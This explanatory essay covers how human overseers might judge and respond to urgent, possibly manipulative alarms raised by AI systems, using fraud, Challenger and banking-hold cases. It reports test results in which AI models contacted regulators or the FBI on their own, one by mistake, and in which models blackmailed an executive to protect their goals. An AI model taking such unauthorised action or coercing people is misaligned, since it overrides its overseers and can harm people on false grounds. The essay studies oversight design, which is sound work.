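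Markopolos's complaint would have counted as unsubstantiated, because Cheung's team wrote that it had found no evidence of fraud when it recommended closing its investigation in November 2007. Madoff used the SEC's inquiries to reassure hesitant investors, so a failed check made a false case more convincing. An employer may also make the opposite error and accept a convenient accusation without testing it properly.

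Hotline figures also do not measure manipulation, because most people whose reports fail have probably misunderstood something or lacked evidence, and few set out to deceive anyone. The figures do not apply directly to AI systems either, because these systems can send far more reports than an employee can.

Kotz recommended that people with experience of the subject review a tip before the SEC drops it, and that the SEC record who made the decision and why. Judging a source's manner takes less time, which makes it tempting for an agency that needs to set aside weak reports quickly. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals. More than 24,000 were whistleblower tips, and two people had sent over 14,000 of those.

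### Alarms raised by AI systems

AI systems have raised both sound and mistaken alarms in tests. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes a scenario in which the model worked for a fictional drug company and had instructions to act boldly on its values. The model found evidence that the company planned to falsify clinical trial safety data, and it sent US regulators an urgent email reporting this. The evidence in the scenario supported the accusation, but Anthropic warned that such interventions could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

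A model can also send an urgent, alarming message because it is mistaken, without trying to manipulate anyone. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that it had closed the business. When the account was still charged the usual fee of $2 a day, the model tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Anyone who looked up the fee would have found the mistake.

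Both models are old, and newer ones may judge such situations better. The tests still show why developers hesitate to let a model contact the authorities on its own. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. Claude may voice a concern in the conversation, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel provided by someone with the authority to do so. Anthropic says some Claude models working inside the company have direct ways to escalate concerns.

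This policy makes the overseer's response more important. An employee whose manager ignores a warning may be able to go to a regulator, as Markopolos did, but a model that follows the constitution may have nobody to tell except the overseer.

A good channel for raising concerns may also make models less likely to use harmful pressure. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) tested ten models in a scenario where a model could blackmail an executive to protect its goals. The models did so in about 39% of trials without safeguards, and in about 1% when they could instead use an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. This suggests that models sometimes use coercion because they have no legitimate way to be heard, although the scenario was artificial and concerned a model's own goals more than its warnings about other people.

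### What happens if pressing hard is always punished

An overseer might decide to reject every message that contains pressure, and developers might train models to avoid sending any. This could silence honest systems. Suppose a system believes there is a probability p that a danger is real. It gains B if it raises an alarm that turns out to be right and loses C if the alarm turns out to be false. It also loses K for pressing hard, whether or not it is right. It will raise the alarm only if

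pB − (1 − p)C − K > 0, or p > (C + K) ÷ (B + C)

With B = 10 and C = 1, the table shows how sure the system must be before it speaks.

| Penalty for pressing hard (K) | Minimum probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 10 | 100% |

With a penalty of 3, the system stays silent about a danger to which it gives a one-in-three chance of being real. With a penalty of 10, it never gains by speaking. Real systems may not calculate this way, but training that rewards some responses and penalizes others can push them toward similar behavior.

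The system could also avoid the penalty by understating the danger. People did this before the Challenger launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. By five the next morning, NASA managers were telling the director of the Marshall center that Thiokol and NASA had resolved the concern. The launch director heard nothing about it. The commission also found that as the joint problems grew more numerous and severe, NASA minimized them in management briefings.

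Fear has a similar effect on people who might report fraud. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that many of the private investors who had doubted Madoff asked his office not to name them. Some called after the report came out to make sure it hadn't.

Penalizing urgent or frightening language may do little to stop manipulators, since the persuasion experiments suggest that they can drop it without losing much influence. But an honest system facing a three o'clock deadline has to mention the deadline, because the overseer needs to know about it.

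If false alarms carried no penalty at all, a system would gain by raising an alarm at any probability of harm above zero, and the overseer might stop reading the alarms. It is better to penalize careless false alarms than forceful wording, and to judge carelessness by what the system knew and could have checked at the time. When a system accurately reports a one-in-ten chance of harm, the harm usually won't happen, but the report is not a mistake.

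### What distinguished the true alarms

The table compares the true warnings with the false messages on the features that an overseer could have seen at the time.

| Case | Could someone test the main claim independently? | Attitude to outside checks | Step requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markopolos | Yes, from trading records | Offered more evidence and named people to interview | An investigation |
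| Thiokol engineers | Partly, from test and flight records | Brought in more engineers and managers | A delay |
| Scoular fraud | Yes, by calling the chief executive | Ruled out every contact except those it supplied | Transfers that were hard to reverse |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fraud report | Yes, by looking up the fee | Asked an outside authority to step in | A criminal investigation |

Urgency and secrecy would have been poor guides to who was honest in these cases. Markopolos wanted lawyers kept out and the Thiokol engineers had less than a day to argue against the launch, while Madoff was running a fraud and the SEC had years to check his claims.

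The attitude to outside checks worked better. Markopolos objected to lawyers but still gave the SEC other people to ask, so he would have passed a test of whether he accepted some outside check, which the Scoular emails would have failed. The size of the requested step also helped, because an investigation or a short delay does little harm if the warning is false. But the size of the step can count against an honest system, as it would have with Claude Opus 4, which went straight to regulators with a well-supported accusation.

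Specific claims are useful mainly because someone can test them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's complaint about the $2 fee was as specific as anything in Markopolos's report, but it was wrong. A few cases chosen for their known outcomes also cannot show how reliable these features would be across thousands of ordinary messages. To measure that, an organization would have to record the features of every alarm before checking it, then check a random sample of the alarms it would otherwise have dismissed.

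## Deciding what to do with a flagged case

An overseer who notices signs of manipulation, or whose detector flags a message, may have less than an hour to respond and no way to tell whether the system is honest. But they can often choose a response that works tolerably well either way. Banks face a similar problem when a customer seems to be paying a scammer, and their experience shows which responses help.

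Suppose the system in the release case asks for more than before. At two o'clock, it tells the overseer to stop the three o'clock release, say nothing to the usual reviewer, and permanently delete the dataset, including copies two partner universities already hold.

### Six steps

1. Record the signs. Copy the sentences that contain them before replying, because later messages may change how the first one seems.
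2. Ask the system to restate its case without them.
3. Name an outside check and see whether the system accepts it.
4. Split the request into parts that the agency can undo and parts that it can't.
5. Take the cheapest step that would protect people if the alarm were true.
6. Decide the rest after the check.

The restatement might be ten lines long and cover the weakness, the evidence, the source of the deadline and the action requested. It should leave out comments on the overseer's abilities and the reviewer's motives, but it should state any real deadline as a plain fact. This gives the statistician a calm description of what to test. The calm tone is not evidence of honesty, because any capable system can write calmly when asked.

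For the outside check, the overseer picks one record at random and proposes that the statistician try to identify the patient from a public register. While the statistician works, the overseer can deal with the request in parts.

| Part of the request | Can the agency undo it? | What the overseer does now |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the three o'clock release | Yes, by rescheduling it | Postpones it for one day |
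| Say nothing to the reviewer | Yes, by telling him later | Agrees for one day |
| Delete every copy of the dataset | No | Waits for the test |

If the deadline is only minutes away, the overseer should postpone the release first and go through the other steps afterward.

### What the signs do to the probability

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of such alarms are manipulative. Urgency appears in 90% of manipulative alarms and 80% of genuine ones. When the overseer proposes outside checks, the system refuses them all in 60% of manipulative alarms and 5% of genuine ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 alarms.

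| | Manipulative | Genuine | Share that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Urgent | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| Urgent, and the system refuses every check | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| Urgent, and the system accepts a check | 36 | 684 | 5% |

The overseer can get the same result by multiplying the odds of manipulation by each sign's likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 9, urgency multiplies them by 90 ÷ 80, and refusal multiplies them by 60 ÷ 5:

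1/9 × 1.125 × 12 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 60%. Nearly all the change comes from the refusal, and almost none from urgency.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that urgency and refusals are independent within each group. A real emergency can break that assumption by leaving no time for a check. If the 5% figure came from calmer cases, and honest systems facing a deadline refused every check 30% of the time, the third row would contain 216 genuine alarms instead of 36, and the probability of manipulation would be 20% instead of 60%. The overseer should therefore estimate the refusal rate from past alarms that were also urgent. They should also count refusals of the statistician, the manager and an auditor as one sign, since all three probably have the same motive.

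### What each response costs

Suppose that doing everything the system asks causes 100 units of harm if the alarm is false, because the agency destroys years of records, and none if it is true. Ignoring a true alarm causes 20 units of harm to the patients whose names become public. Postponing the release causes 3 units and prevents 15 of those 20. It can't prevent the other 5, which come from the copies at the partner universities.

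If p is the probability that the alarm is false, the expected costs are:

- Do everything: 100p
- Ignore the alarm: 20(1 − p)
- Postpone the release: 3 + 5(1 − p)

For now, treat every manipulative alarm as false and every genuine one as true.

| Situation | p | Do everything | Ignore | Postpone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, no check proposed yet | 11% | 11.1 | 17.8 | 7.4 |
| The system refuses every check | 60% | 60.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
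| The system accepts a check | 5% | 5.0 | 19.0 | 7.8 |

Postponing has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 8% and 80%, which includes both 11% and 60%, so the overseer doesn't need an accurate estimate. This depends on postponing causing only a small loss. If that loss were more than 12.5, then at every probability one of the other two responses would be better.

Postponing the release can be better than deleting the dataset as soon as the system accepts a check, because honest systems make mistakes. The last row seems to favor deletion, but it leaves those mistakes out. If 10% of genuine alarms are sincere errors, the chance that the alarm is false rises from 5% to 14.5%. The expected loss is then 14.5 from deleting the dataset and about 7.3 from postponing the release. An overseer who deleted data whenever a system agreed to a check would also teach manipulative systems to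 agree.

The statistician's result will usually matter more than anything in the message. For example, the hypothetical check from earlier leads an overseer to accept 95% of true cases and 10% of false ones.

| Before the test | After it supports the alarm | After it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 11% chance that the alarm is false | 1% | 69% |
| 60% chance that the alarm is false | 14% | 96% |

If a test supports the alarm, it almost cancels the effect of the system's refusals. Even then, the overseer may not need to delete anything, because the agency might fix the weakness by removing one column. If the statistician cannot identify the patient, the overseer could have a few more records tested before letting the release go ahead the next day.

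### Holding a suspicious payment

Some financial firms already follow a similar procedure. By 2020, thirty US states had adopted rules that let brokers and investment advisers hold a suspicious payment from an older customer's account and call someone the customer trusted. The rules did not require either step.

Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, compared states that adopted the rules, before and after adoption, with states that had not. Firms' reports of suspected financial abuse fell by about 9% of their average level in the first year and 23% in the second. Reports could have fallen just because a phone call cleared up the suspicion, so the researchers also looked at crimes recorded by police. Financial crimes against people aged 65 and over fell by 3.9% and then 7.2%, relative to crimes against people aged 50 to 64 in the same states.

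The effect on reports was stronger where older people were more socially isolated, which fits the idea that an outside contact helps most when a victim has few others. The researchers found no rise in regulatory actions against advisers, and so no sign that advisers were abusing their new powers. But the study cannot separate the effect of the holds from that of the calls. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that nine out of ten cases were handled by reaching the trusted contact, and that the power to hold a payment was kept in reserve.

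About half of US states have similar laws for banks. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025) reports that more than half of the bankers in those states have used them.

FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, wants to let firms briefly delay payments by customers of any age. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) calls this a "speed bump" and sets conditions that would also suit an overseer. The firm must reasonably believe that someone is trying to defraud the customer. Within two business days, it must tell the customer and their trusted contact about the delay and the reason for it, but it need not tell anyone it suspects of taking part. The delay is meant to let the firm talk to the customer away from the scammer. The January draft allowed a delay of five business days, and the version that FINRA (2026) filed with the SEC in August allows ten.

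FINRA acknowledges that a delay could make investors miss opportunities or move their accounts elsewhere, but could not estimate the cost. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer's instructions over fraud concerns* describes one complaint about a delay, from a New Zealand customer who had asked his bank to pay $500,000 for gold. The bank refused because of the amount, the risks of investing in gold and the fact that scammers had caught him a week earlier. He complained that the delay had made the gold more expensive. The scheme's *Fraud check delays well worth the inconvenience, says Banking Ombudsman* (2026) reports that the ombudsman did not uphold this complaint, but that the customer accepted $1,500 for how the bank had communicated its reasons. An overseer who postpones a release should therefore tell the waiting researchers why, as far as confidentiality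 allows.

British evidence on wider effects comes from a different policy, which since October 2024 has required banks to refund most people whom scammers trick into sending a payment. This gives banks a strong reason to stop such payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these scams averaged about 21% less after the policy began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks' other costs, such as fraud prevention and claims handling, rose by an estimated £44–56 million a year. Some payments, mainly riskier ones, became slower or more awkward, but the evaluators found little evidence of wider harm to consumers. Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. The policy applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group and could not isolate the effect of holding payments.

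### Calling the customer back

A hold gives the bank time to call the customer, but there is less evidence on how well the calls work. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, published figures from individual firms, mostly for 2021, in a paper arguing for longer holds. Banks' systems raised alerts on only 0.04% to 0.2% of payments. At one firm that was willing to hold payments for several days, staff resolved 92% of confirmed scams on the same day. These figures suggest that most checks can be quick, but they don't show how many customers would have lost money without a call.

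UK Finance also describes three customers who did not believe their bank's warnings. An 82-year-old woman wanted to send £475,000 to a man she considered a good friend, and each time the bank refused, she proposed another way to pay. She gave up only after the police visited and her family got involved. Another customer was hostile to the police officer who came about his investment, but changed his mind after the officer returned when his son was there. The third, aged 76, repeatedly had the bank remove its blocks, even after police came to the branch, and lost £262,000.

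In both successful cases, relatives joined the conversation. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that an overseer who has spent all afternoon with a persuasive system should bring in a colleague who has not.

A call can also fail because the person answering doesn't ask the right questions. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank missed warning signs of scam during phone call with customer* describes a New Zealand customer who called his bank to set up an international payment to scammers. He explained what the payment was for and mentioned that an earlier one had come back, but the bank missed the warning signs. Another case involved a fake investment with an overseas bank. According to the scheme's *Bank pays $217,000 for failing to act on warning signs*, contacting that bank directly would very probably have exposed the scam. The ombudsman held the customer's own bank responsible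 for 70% of the loss and the customer for 30%.

### Why a right to cancel does less

Consumer law often gives buyers a cooling-off period to cancel a contract after signing it. In the United States, this lasts three days for certain sales. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that had to offer this right and found that few customers cancelled. Among sellers who gave only written notice of the right, 53% said that no buyer ever used it, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about it. Some buyers were no doubt happy with their purchase, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports Sovern's view that others realize too late that they want out.

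An Australian study had similar results. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when the alternative was subjectively better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to go ahead. Consumer Action's *Cooling off doesn't work* adds that salespeople use the right to cancel as false reassurance when pressing people to buy. The group wants sales to lapse unless the buyer confirms them afterward.

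A cooling-off period leaves the decision in force unless the buyer reverses it, whereas a hold stops the payment before it goes through. An overseer should therefore be wary when a system's argument includes "Approve it now, and you can always reverse it tomorrow." It would be safer to have the approval expire unless someone renews it after seeing the result of the check.

Viet Nam News' *Cooling-off period asked for large online transfers to curb fraud* reports that Vietnam's central bank has ordered banks to delay certain large online transfers by at least 24 hours. Unless customers choose other settings, the delay will apply to transfers of about $15,200 or more to anyone they have not sent that much in the past year. Customers will be able to cancel a transfer during the wait. Banks have until March 2027 to prepare, so there are no results yet.

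### A second signature

Many organizations require two people to approve a risky step. Hospitals have studied this most closely, because two nurses often check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The difference is about 29%, but it amounts to less than one error per 1,000 medications, and the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that it mattered clinically. Double-checking also takes up nurses' time and can make each nurse feel less responsible.

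A later systematic review, described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Most of the comparisons it covered did not establish whether the second check was independent.

Double checks in hospitals are often done poorly. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item they completed most often. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed check does not prove that two people checked independently, because the first nurse may have told the second what to expect. Interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low make nurses less likely to check properly.

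A second approver at the health agency could easily fall into the same routine. If the overseer forwards the system's message with the note "Looks right to me, please sign," the approver may read only the note. The overseer should send the calm restatement and the data without an opinion, and ask the approver to write down what they tested and found. The agency should also require a second approval only for steps it can't undo, since people who sign forty forms a day will not examine each one.

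### How the procedure can go wrong

The system may influence the check even if the overseer chooses the checker, so the statistician should work from a copy of the original data that the system cannot change. Someone may also want the precaution itself, such as a delay. In a New Zealand case reported by Edmunds, a woman in her eighties had asked her bank to check with her before acting on any instructions from her son about her term deposits. He blocked one of her transactions, and the bank put a hold on her money. The bank later had to pay her $10,000. Before postponing anything, the overseer should ask who would gain from a delay and keep count of how often the same system has requested one.

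Postponing a decision is also the same as refusing if the chance to act will disappear during the wait, so the overseer should consider everything that would be lost by refusing. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Customer’s instruction did not release bank from obligation to check crypto-currency payment* (2025) describes a customer who had called ahead about a $20,000 cryptocurrency purchase. The bank stopped the payment anyway, and he had great difficulty reaching the fraud team. He said that missing the best time to buy had cost him $9,000.

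Deadlines for ending a hold can create the same problem. At one British firm that UK Finance describes, staff had to cancel any payment they had not resolved by the next working day, which happened after 38% of alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment after 8% of alerts, but after the other 30%, the firm never learned whether it had stopped a scam, lost a genuine payment or sent the customer to another bank. According to Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*, later legislation lets British banks delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, provided they tell the payer why.

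US firms have the opposite problem, because their holds on older customers' accounts can already last 55 business days. In a 2020 survey, about 53% of firms told FINRA they had been unable to resolve some matter within 25 business days, and some say the authorities never answer their requests for updates. FINRA now proposes a maximum of 145 business days, or nearly seven months. In InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, a trade group objects that investors who have done nothing wrong could face "months-long freezes". For the patient records, the overseer should decide at the start who will end the postponement, when, and what will happen if the statistician has not finished. A sensible default might be to wait one more day and then have the manager decide.

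Finally, the overseer may forget to follow up on an alarm that was right. The statistician confirms the weakness, a programmer fixes it, and the release goes ahead a day late. If the log still shows only "flagged for urgency and secrecy", the next overseer will treat that entry as evidence against the system. Developers who train the system on such logs could also discourage honest warnings. The overseer should add the result of the check to the log and tell the system that its warning was correct, even if some of its methods were not. If overseers record the result for every alarm, the agency could eventually replace the invented 10%, 60% and 5% with its own figures.
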